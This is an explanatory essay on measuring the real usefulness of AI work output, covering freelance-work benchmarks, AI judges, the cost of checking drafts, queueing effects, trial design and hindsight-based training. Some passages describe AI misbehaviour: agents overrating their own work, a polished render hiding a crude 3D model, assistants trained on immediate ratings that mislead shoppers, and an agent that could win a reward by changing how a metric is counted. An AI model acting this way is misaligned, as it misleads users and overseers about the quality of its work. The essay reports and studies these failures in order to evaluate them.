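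Graders often use checklists for office work. Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and an AI model checks each answer against a list of facts the answer should contain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February, at 30%. Brand and Burnham consider this method reasonable because the answers are fairly objective, such as the value of a company's payments to shareholders under a new legal structure.

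A report can meet every requirement but be hard to follow, or read well but leave out something the client asked for, so checklists and direct comparisons can favor different models. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often than Claude Opus 5.5. But when a judge compares their work directly, Opus is slightly ahead, with 1,800 Elo points to 1,785. That lead means Opus would win only about 52 of 100 comparisons, so it may not matter much.

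### What a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real transaction. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects for it, mostly jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project took the professional 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

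An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators forgive minor flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. A project passes if a majority of the evaluators accept it, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

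The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. An evaluator making an overall judgment can reject an ugly logo even if the brief had no requirement about its appearance.

This standard is stricter than asking which of two AI models did better, since the better of two videos can still be bad. It is also closer to what somebody commissioning the work needs to know. But the evaluators only imagine being the client. They don't have to build the house or manufacture the ring, so they may never discover a fault that would emerge when somebody tried.

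Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need conversations with the client, and work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded most content writing, because AI could already do many of those jobs. These exclusions make the benchmark practical to run, but they leave few projects that resemble the documents office workers complain about.

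When the researchers published the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That rate was based on 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished. If Fable had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 of 240 projects.

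The rate has more than doubled again since then. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had a rate of 41.3% in Anthropic's comparison of 9 November, about twice that of Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

Better working conditions explain some of the rise. Many of the original agents had an hour for each project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents were often too optimistic about their own work, as Greenblatt had also found. But most of the improvement probably comes from the models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after earlier improvements to the agents' time limits and software, and in July three models with similar working conditions scored between 6.3% and 15.8%.

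At an automation rate of 41.3%, a firm that commissioned ten such projects would get about four it could use. Someone would have to check all ten to find them, and the rate doesn't include the time this takes. It also doesn't show how much of the rejected work someone could fix with little work.

### Broken work and work that only looks right

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators described in about 400 reviews. Some of the work had more than one fault.

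| Fault | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Most of these failures aren't workslop, because nobody would mistake the results for finished work. A client knows at once that something is wrong when she orders an eight-minute video and gets eight seconds, or when a file won't open, and she can usually tell when a drawing looks like a child's. Such failures waste her time, but she is unlikely to pass the work on or base a decision on it.

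The inconsistencies are closer to workslop. In one project, a house looked different from one picture to the next, though each picture might have looked convincing alone. In another, the floor plan didn't match the client's sketches, which a person would notice only by comparing them. A builder who relied on such a plan could lose much more money than the drawing cost.

However, these figures can't establish how often AI work merely looks right. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review and were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. If a video was far too short, they didn't need to check whether its narration was accurate. The table can therefore omit hidden faults in work that also had an obvious one.

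With newer models, faults that are hard to spot may account for more of the rejections. In July, one project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have thought the design existed. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was far better than earlier attempts, but a close look showed careless work on the prongs that hold the stone. These are selected examples and don't show how common such faults are. But if files open and videos run to their full length, a growing share of the remaining faults will take effort to find.

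The evaluators will then need more time, as the researchers expect. The reported 94.4% agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because almost all the work failed in 2025. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers' audit is better evidence. They rechecked all the AI work that evaluators had passed, and in a random sample of 50 projects they found no wrongly rejected work. Agreement between evaluators would be much more informative now that some models pass two projects in five.

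### Tasks that come with everything needed

Benchmark tasks also differ from office work in what the agent knows at the start. Brand and Burnham find that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply all the relevant information and very little else. Agents in both benchmarks work alone from one written request and submit one result. They can't ask what the client meant or respond to comments. APEX-Agents is more realistic in that its folders contain duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, and the agent has to work out what matters. But even there the agent doesn't need to know the company's strategy or its unwritten rules.

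The hollow business plan had no budget or staffing, but the same model might write a good plan and get a high score on a benchmark that provided the company's accounts and a list of its employees. Although the score would be correct, it wouldn't predict the quality of the plan a colleague gets by typing two sentences into a chatbot without attaching any documents.

Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. It still had the reference files, so the test was easier than many real requests, where someone else knows the necessary information but hasn't written it down.

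Brand and Burnham expect real usefulness to rise with scores. They would take a near-perfect score to mean that people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, rather than that their jobs would end. But they don't know what the benchmarks do to make experts think like a customer with money at stake, beyond the Remote Labor Index's instruction to imagine a reasonable client. Experts who don't think that way might judge the work by superficial features.

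### Can AI do the judging?

Human judging is slow and expensive. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists this as a limitation because it restricts how often the team can test new agents. OpenAI trained an AI grader for GDPval to predict which version of a piece of work an expert would prefer. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full substitute for experts.

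The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both versions of the work in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
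|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge passed everything that people passed, people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work it passed and at least 56% of the Opus work, so a company that used this judge to approve deliveries would send its clients more bad work than good.

The team's explanation is that judging the work well takes the same skills as doing it. To detect the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and examine it, and current agents operate such programs poorly. The earlier AI models' failures may also have been obvious enough for a weak judge to catch. If so, a judge calibrated on those models can look reliable and then fail on newer ones.

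The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90. An AI judge can therefore help a developer check whether a new version of an agent is better than the previous one. But a client needs to know whether the work is good enough to pay for, and the judge's estimates of that were off by a factor of two or three.

AI models may be unreliable even at ranking research proposals. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had AI models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

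Much of the difference between newer and older models could be luck, because a model that guessed on all 92 pairs would often score anywhere from 45% to 55%, and occasionally 60%. The results therefore don't show that newer models judge research worse. People also agree with the expert labels on only an estimated 77% of the pairs, and some of the labels may be wrong. But the rerun gives no sign that progress on other tasks has carried over to this one. Until it does, using a model to choose between safety proposals may be little better than tossing a coin, and the model's written reasons could make the choice look much better founded than it is.

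## How can an evaluation count checking, repair and missed errors?

Even the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark closest to a real sale, stops once evaluators have decided whether a client would accept the work. A company choosing whether to give its staff an AI assistant also needs to know how long people spend checking and repairing drafts, and how many errors still reach the people who use the result. Lijo proposes a way to measure both in a paper named after an accident the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth had while trying to shave with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds, but cut himself and spent two minutes putting on a bandage.

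Lijo imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, which would take 90 minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with the accounts, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, accepts it without checking the figures and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst saves 28 minutes more than the first, but somebody else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

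### Putting a price on missed errors

To compare the two ways of working, an evaluator assigns similar tasks at random to be done with or without AI. The clock runs from when a worker receives the task until they hand over the finished work, so it includes writing prompts, waiting, checking and repair. *Time saved* is

1 − (average time with AI / average time without AI).

*Excess escaped defects* is the difference in how often the finished work still contains a defect:

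share of work with a defect, with AI − share of work with a defect, without AI.

A defect is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented source. In a *blind audit*, someone looks for defects in the finished work of both groups without knowing which work involved AI. The audit includes the group without AI because people make mistakes too. If AI catches more of their mistakes than it adds, the difference (defects with AI minus defects without it) is negative.

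An assistant that makes work faster without adding defects is easy to recommend. If it makes work faster but adds defects, the decision depends on how much a defect costs. Lijo therefore calculates the *break-even defect cost*, which is the number of minutes saved per task divided by the excess escaped defects. Suppose that AI saves 18 minutes per task, and that three more pieces of work in every hundred contain a defect. The break-even cost is

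18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes.

Over a hundred tasks, the company saves 1,800 minutes and gets three extra defects, so the assistant saves time overall only if dealing with each defect takes less than 600 minutes on average. A wrong colour on a slide takes far less, but the counting error in Lin's weekly report could have taken far more.

Lijo borrowed the idea from health economics, where researchers compare treatments by what each extra unit of health costs. The approach lets readers judge results by what is at stake for them. But it counts every defect equally, so a ruinous error has the same weight as a misspelled name. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting serious defects separately.

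The calculation also works for an assistant that makes people slower but more accurate. Such an assistant is worth using only if a defect costs *more* than the break-even figure. In one trial that Lijo lists, doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned somewhat better. Nobody can calculate a break-even cost for them because the trial reported quality as a score, not an error rate. Most published claims about time saved also lack an error rate.

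### How much checking is worth doing

Lijo also has a mathematical model of how long a sensible person should check a draft. Suppose that the draft contains one important error or none, and that a reviewer looks through it at a steady rate. If there is an error, her chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra minute helps less than the one before.

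Now suppose that an error takes 10 minutes to repair if she finds it and costs somebody 600 minutes if she doesn't. Finding it saves 590 minutes. At the start, each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, so checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error is above

5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%.

She should use the drafts unchecked if they are wrong less often than that, and otherwise keep checking until the chance that she has missed an error falls to 0.85%. The table shows the results for models of different quality.

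| Share of drafts with an error | Time spent checking | Share of finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Replacing the worst model with one that makes thirty times fewer errors saves the reviewer 17 minutes but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because she stops checking at the same level of risk with either model. The finished work becomes more accurate only when the model is so good that she doesn't check at all.

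She can finish sooner and miss fewer errors if they are easier to find. Suppose the draft links each figure to its source, which cuts the average search from five minutes to two and a half. The threshold then falls to 0.42%, so half as many errors get through. She also spends about eight minutes checking instead of twelve when drafts are wrong 10% of the time. A developer may therefore improve the finished work more by making the assistant's claims easier to check than by making the assistant slightly more accurate.

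The calculation also helps explain why people pass on work without reading it. It applies to a reviewer who cares about all 600 minutes, but in an office most of that loss falls on other people. If the sender's share of the loss from a missed error is equivalent to only 60 minutes, counting apologies and damage to her reputation, her threshold is 5 / (60 − 10) = 10%. Even if she were diligent and judged the AI accurately, she would send drafts unchecked when almost one in ten contained an important error.

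Misjudging the model does further harm. Suppose that 30% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 3% do. She spends about 12 minutes less checking and repairing each draft, so she looks more productive. But ten times as many errors get through (8.5% instead of 0.85%). She loses about 46 minutes per draft to the extra errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten would waste only about seven minutes on unnecessary checking. Someone who is unsure how good a model is should therefore err on the side of distrust.

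A user can estimate an AI assistant's error rate by checking a sample of its drafts, but showing that the drafts no longer need checking takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the user needs about 352 drafts in a row without an error, because a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.85%. The drafts also have to come from the kind of task the user plans to stop checking, so a good record on expense summaries doesn't justify trusting the assistant's market research.

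Real checking is more complicated. A business plan can have many errors, repairs can introduce new ones, and reviewers sometimes change things that were right, as Wynter's agents did. The exact numbers also depend on the shape of the detection curve. For example, if the reviewer stops as soon as she finds an error, slightly fewer errors get through when the model is worse. When Lijo tried other curves, the constant of 0.85% no longer held, but excessive trust never made the finished work better. That conclusion depends on little more than the assumption that people check less when they expect fewer errors.

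### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model in his experiment with financial briefs and planted errors, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup in the accounts as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. Checking everything in a draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

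When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either everything or nothing, rather than increasing its checking gradually. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews, and at rates of 10% or more it always checked every line.

Lijo then planted errors in 30% of drafts and told the reviewer that only 3% had one. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When it was given the correct rate, none did. Using the times the instructions assigned to checks and missed errors, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors. The reviewer still corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so it hadn't become worse at recognising mistakes.

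Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. A company that tells an AI reviewer how reliable the drafts usually are may therefore weaken the review, even if it also warns the reviewer not to trust that record.

The experiment tested only one AI reviewer and no people. The reviewer did what its instructions implied, since a full check isn't worthwhile at an error rate of 3%. A person with a deadline might trust a draft for different reasons. All the errors were planted, because the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison without planted errors, having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the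 review corrected nothing. A second reviewer wastes money if the drafts contain no errors, but the company can learn that only by auditing them.

### Faster and wrong, faster and right

People can also work faster but make more mistakes with AI. In 2023, researchers gave 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case designed to be difficult for GPT-4. The consultants had to advise a clothing company which of its three brands to invest in. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

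| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to using it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

From these figures, Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 on this task saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong recommendation took less than about 49 minutes of a consultant's time in the second group, or 47 in the third. That is hard to believe of advice on where to invest, since the company might spend months acting on it.

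Wrong recommendations were also more convincing when consultants wrote them with AI. Graders who had not been told the right answer rated the recommendations written with AI 18% to 25% higher for coherence, and they still favored AI when comparing only wrong recommendations. Someone who measured only perceived quality would have concluded that GPT-4 made the consultants both faster and better.

The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but the results would look the same if they had judged its reliability correctly and not cared much about making an error in an experiment. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate, which would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also chose a task on which the model would struggle. On 18 product-development tasks that suited it better, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and their answers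 scored at least 30% higher. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the case is most useful as an example of how to count.

AI can also make people both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for courts that review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. It recommends an answer on whether each legal requirement is met and quotes the passage or table that supports that answer. The reviewer can open the quoted source in the original file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. They scored the students' decisions against labels that at least two of three trained annotators had agreed on.

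Students with the assistant took 25.9% less time per requirement, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. Because both measures improved, there is no need to calculate a break-even cost. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For one such requirement, the account balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, those with the assistant made 62% fewer errors. This fits Lijo's argument that easier checking can improve both speed and quality, but the trial didn't test a version without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations contributed.

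The students still accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that people without the assistant would have got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. They had up to ten minutes for each case, whereas court staff take about four. A busier reviewer might open fewer of the quoted passages. Worledge and colleagues also had clear legal requirements to score against. Someone evaluating a business plan has no such requirements and must decide in advance what would count as a defect.

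### When the work waits in a queue

Averages can hide another cost. Reviewers usually have other work waiting, and a single draft that goes badly wrong can hold up everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to a team that checks AI drafts and repairs the errors it missed. If the team can do one hour of work per hour and tasks arrive at random, the average wait before it starts on a task is

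(arrival rate × average of the squared task times) / (2 × (1 − arrival rate × average task time)).

Because task lengths are squared, long tasks have a disproportionately large effect on waiting time. A new task is more likely to arrive during a long task than during a short one, and it then has longer to wait.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without AI, a task takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 hours. With AI, every task needs 0.3 hours of review, and 5% of tasks also need eight hours of rework. The average falls to

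0.3 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.7 hours,

which looks like a saving of 30%. The average of the squared times, however, rises from 1.09 to 3.53. If 0.8 tasks arrive per hour, the average waits are

without AI: (0.8 × 1.09) / (2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 2.2 hours

with AI: (0.8 × 3.53) / (2 × (1 − 0.56)) = 3.2 hours.

The average task takes less of the team's time, but people wait an hour longer for the team to start theirs. The rare eight-hour repairs cause the whole increase. If 40% of tasks needed one hour of rework instead, the average task would still take 0.7 hours, but the wait would drop to about 40 minutes.

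The comparison changes when the team is busier.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait without AI | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 0.8 | 2.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 0.95 | 10.4 hours | 5.0 hours |

When more than about 0.88 tasks arrive an hour, the time AI saves matters more than the occasional long repair. At 1.2 tasks an hour, the backlog of a team without AI would keep growing. The team could stop this by using AI on more than 56% of tasks. But however quickly AI produces drafts, it can only help an overloaded team keep up if review and rework together take less time than doing the tasks by hand.

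The example treats the rework as part of the original task, so everybody else waits until the team has finished it. A real team might do the short tasks before a long repair, which would reduce the average wait. Bartolucci and Vivo also treat the team as a single worker and have no data from a real office. Their formula is well established, but nobody has shown how often AI-assisted work has such a long tail of rework. A careless contractor could also cause the same pattern without any AI involved.

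They also show why overloaded reviewers may check less. A minute spent on one draft delays every task waiting behind it, so checking becomes more expensive as the queue grows. In their model, a reviewer should check a draft only if the chance that it contains an error is above

cost of an hour of her time / (speed at which checking removes risk × cost of a missed error).

This threshold rises when the queue makes the reviewer's time scarcer. She then passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In one of the paper's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. She therefore becomes more selective about what she checks even though more drafts need checking.

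The same thing happens in Lijo's model. If every minute of checking also delays other work by a minute, his threshold doubles to about 1.7%, and twice as many errors get through. A manager who sees these errors might blame tired or careless reviewers and tell them to be more thorough, but that would lengthen the queue. Hiring another reviewer or sending fewer drafts would deal with the cause.

### Running a trial

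A company can combine these ideas in its own trial. It should first list tasks from its normal workload, write down what would count as a defect in each, and ask the people who will do them how long they expect each one to take. It should then randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI. The list has to come first because people may otherwise hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand, as developers did in METR's second experiment. The company should also record any task that someone refuses after the random assignment.

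Assigning individual tasks at random can mislead if they all go to the same reviewers. If an AI-assisted report needs eight hours of repair, tasks done without AI will also wait behind it, so both groups get slower and the comparison shows little difference. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, a *switchback* experiment, in which the whole system alternates between using the tool and not using it. A team might switch every few weeks, in a random order. Repairs of AI-assisted work will often arrive after the team has switched back, so the team has to link each repair to the task that caused it and leave out the days just after a switch when comparing waiting times. *Operational Dosage* examines how limited capacity also affects a trial's ability to detect an effect.

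The people who do the tasks can't record everything, because they often don't find out what happened to their work.

| What to record | Who records it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent prompting, waiting, checking and repairing | The person doing the task | Until hand-over |
| Defects in the finished work | A blind auditor | Soon after hand-over |
| Time spent interpreting, correcting or redoing it | Whoever has to do so | Throughout the follow-up |
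| How long the task waited for a reviewer | The task-tracking system | Throughout the trial |
| What the AI cost | The company, in money | Throughout the trial |

The third row is the most important for workslop. For work from both groups, recipients should log the task number, the minutes they spent and what was wrong, preferably without knowing which group the work came from. If they log only work they suspect is AI-generated, the trial will repeat the main weakness of the workslop surveys. Entries also have to be quick to make, or the busiest recipients will stop making them.

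If people outside the measured team do the rework, AI will look much better than it is. In the queueing example, if customers had to do the eight-hour repairs, the team would record 0.3 hours per task and a wait of about three minutes, while its customers would do more work than the team did.

### The audit and the follow-up

An auditor needs enough time and expertise to find faults that aren't obvious. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't include who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Fifteen produced a working model, but 11 of them used the same data to construct the substitute and to predict it. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate without predicting anything useful.

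Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their work, but experts did not rate it more highly. Those who understood their work least handed in the most complete notebooks, 76% complete on average, compared with 30% for those who understood it well. The study is small and exploratory, and the participants who understood their work well might have caught up with more time. Still, the results suggest that an evaluation shouldn't rely on completeness or the worker's confidence.

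An AI grader was not a sufficient substitute for an expert either. Ma and colleagues used one to prepare preliminary scores, which experts then checked. The experts changed only 15 of 160 scores, but mostly because the grader had missed the circular reasoning that made the work worthless.

Auditors miss defects too. If they overlook half the defects in both groups, a true difference of three per hundred will look like 1.5. The break-even point in Lijo's example would then double to 1,200 minutes, making the assistant look better than it is. A company can estimate what share of defects its auditors miss by planting a few known errors in copies of the work. It should also put all the work in the same template, since graders for GDPval sometimes recognised AI work by its punctuation.

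The best way to evaluate work that other people must build on may be to have them build on it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers add a feature to a web application with or without AI, then randomly assigned the results to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. Most of the 151 participants were professionals. The new developers took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the code they received had been written with AI. AI seems to have saved the first group time, with a median reduction of about 31%, without creating measurable extra work for the second.

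This result is encouraging, and the test is more direct than asking recipients how they feel. But Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and their participants wrote the code with an assistant instead of handing over the whole task. An office could test business plans the same way, by having a colleague use each one to prepare the first month's budget.

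The follow-up should be the same length for every task, and long enough for serious failures to appear. A month may be enough for many software bugs, but errors in a sales forecast may not show until the end of the quarter. Detecting rare failures also requires many tasks. In the queueing example, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 AI-assisted tasks in a pilot will need rework. The measured average would then be 0.3 hours per task, when the true average is 0.7.

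### What to report

The report should give time saved, excess escaped defects and the break-even cost, each with the range of values the data allow. It should also give recipients' time separately and show how long the slowest tasks took, because an average hides the long repairs that create queues. If the follow-up has counted the hours spent repairing a defect, the company shouldn't count them again when it estimates what a defect costs.

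Small differences in defect rates are hard to detect. To reliably tell a 5% defect rate from an 8% one, a company would need to audit about 1,050 pieces of work in each group, and more if the same few people do most of the tasks. A smaller trial can still help. Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and could add anywhere from −1 to 7 defects per hundred tasks. Even at 7, AI saves time overall if the average defect takes less than 257 minutes to fix. A company whose defects take an hour to fix can go ahead if it is confident about the 18 minutes, but one whose defects take a week needs better data.

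Companies should be particularly careful with claims that AI does certain kinds of task so reliably that people can skip reviewing the work. Lijo simulates 200 tasks on which a model succeeds exactly 80% of the time, with ten attempts at each. If a company labels a task "reliable" when at least nine attempts succeed, it will label about 38% of the tasks reliable by luck alone, and the model will appear to succeed on those 93% of the time. The company can avoid this inflated rate by using half of the attempts to choose the tasks and the other half to measure success.

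### What the trial can't settle

As with METR's trial, the results can show how much time AI saved on average, but not how much it saved on a particular task. How often AI helped also remains very uncertain. The averages apply only to the workers, tasks and models in the trial, so both the time saved and the number of missed errors may change if the company replaces the model or people start giving it harder work.

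An evaluation of a few months is too short to show whether staff lose the skills they need for checking, or whether colleagues begin to distrust everything they receive. Some harm also never appears in the log. If a company follows a bad plan and makes less money than it could have, it may blame the market, and nobody will record any rework.

The two-group trial also can't show whether defects come from the model or from people who pass its drafts on unread. A third group would help. Its members would use the same AI but have to check a random selection of claims against their sources before handing anything over. If their work had far fewer defects than that of people free to check as they liked, much of the problem would lie in how people use the drafts. The trial would also measure how much time this checking takes. Defects that remained despite careful checking would be a stronger reason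 to change the model or give it information it lacked.

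## Can assistants be trained so that substance is rewarded?

Developers can change what training rewards, most directly by letting raters see the results of the advice before they score it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in the simulated shop they later used to study misleading language.

A customer who rates advice on the spot is really predicting how her purchase will turn out, and the advice can distort that prediction. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the 8K screen she needs, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant convinces her that the chance is 90%, then

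what she expects: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

what she gets on average: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

An immediate rating rewards the assistant for the 0.8. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, another model simulates the purchase, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before she gives her rating. The simulator will make mistakes, but it doesn't use the assistant's claims about the television, so the assistant can't cause those mistakes or gain anything by raising her hopes. Liang and colleagues show that the simulator can even be a copy of the assistant, as long as it isn't shown the conversation.

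In the shop, a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such choices to train small Llama models, and measured how well customers really did on this scale:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys a product that lacks what she needs scores −1.
- Otherwise, her score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. If she pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough, she scores 0.8.

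When training used immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their average score fell below zero. When it used ratings made with hindsight, both rose. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained models. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the need they had been assigned, and rated it again.

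| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A customer who bought nothing would have scored 0, so the first assistant did its customers more harm than good. A company that collected only on-the-spot ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. The participants didn't try the model from before either kind of training, so the study can't separate the benefit of hindsight from the harm of immediate ratings. They also received prepared answers to a few set questions, whereas real customers could have asked follow-up questions.

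An assistant can still sometimes fake usefulness when it is rated in hindsight. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant could have wrongly told them that no product was suitable without losing their approval. An assistant can also exploit a simulator's mistakes, even if it did not cause them. If the simulator wrongly represents every television of a certain brand as having an 8K screen, training will favour recommending that brand.

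### From televisions to business plans

The shop is an easy case because the simulator has a list of the products' features, and nobody has such a list for a business plan. The simulator would have to work out whether customers would buy the product and how competitors would respond. If it took the market figures from the plan, the plan could mislead the simulator just as it misleads a hurried rater. A developer could give the simulator independent figures, but finding them is much of the work that should have gone into the plan. Liang and colleagues accept that long processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

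Waiting for the real outcome removes the need for a simulator, but it is slow, and a company's results also depend on its staff, its rivals and luck. Suppose good plans succeed 55% of the time and hollow ones 45%. A developer would need to follow about 390 plans of each kind to tell the two kinds apart reliably. Each plan's outcome might take a year to arrive, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

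Agents may also be able to tamper with the outcome. Lin's reports showed rising user activity only because the company had changed how it counted activity. If training rewarded an agent with access to the company's data for a rise in that number, the agent could earn the reward much more easily by changing the count than by attracting users.

### Training on what really happened

Forecasting escapes most of these problems. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. They gave the model only articles published before a cutoff date, and it estimated the probability *p* that the event would happen. Another model then checked later news to determine whether it had. The outcomes were already settled by the time of training, so nobody had to wait for them, but they were too recent to be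 in the model's original training data.

The reward was the logarithm of *p*, the model's stated probability, if the event happened and of 1 − *p* if it didn't. This penalized overstated confidence. If a model assigns an event a 60% probability, its expected reward is −0.67 for reporting 60% but −0.98 for reporting 90%.

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, from 0.247 to 0.179, where lower is better. The original model was hardly better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. Training halved the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often events happened. The researchers work for a company that offers a platform for producing such training data, but they have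 published the model and the data, so others can check the result.

The method works because elections and court cases turn out the same way whatever the model predicts. A plan has an outcome only if somebody carries it out, so a developer can't check old newspapers to see how a newly written plan would have done. The questions also resolved within days or weeks. An assistant could learn from the market forecasts inside its plans, but if it chose which forecasts to include, it could stick to safe ones. Since the reward depends only on the final number, the accompanying reasoning could still be empty.

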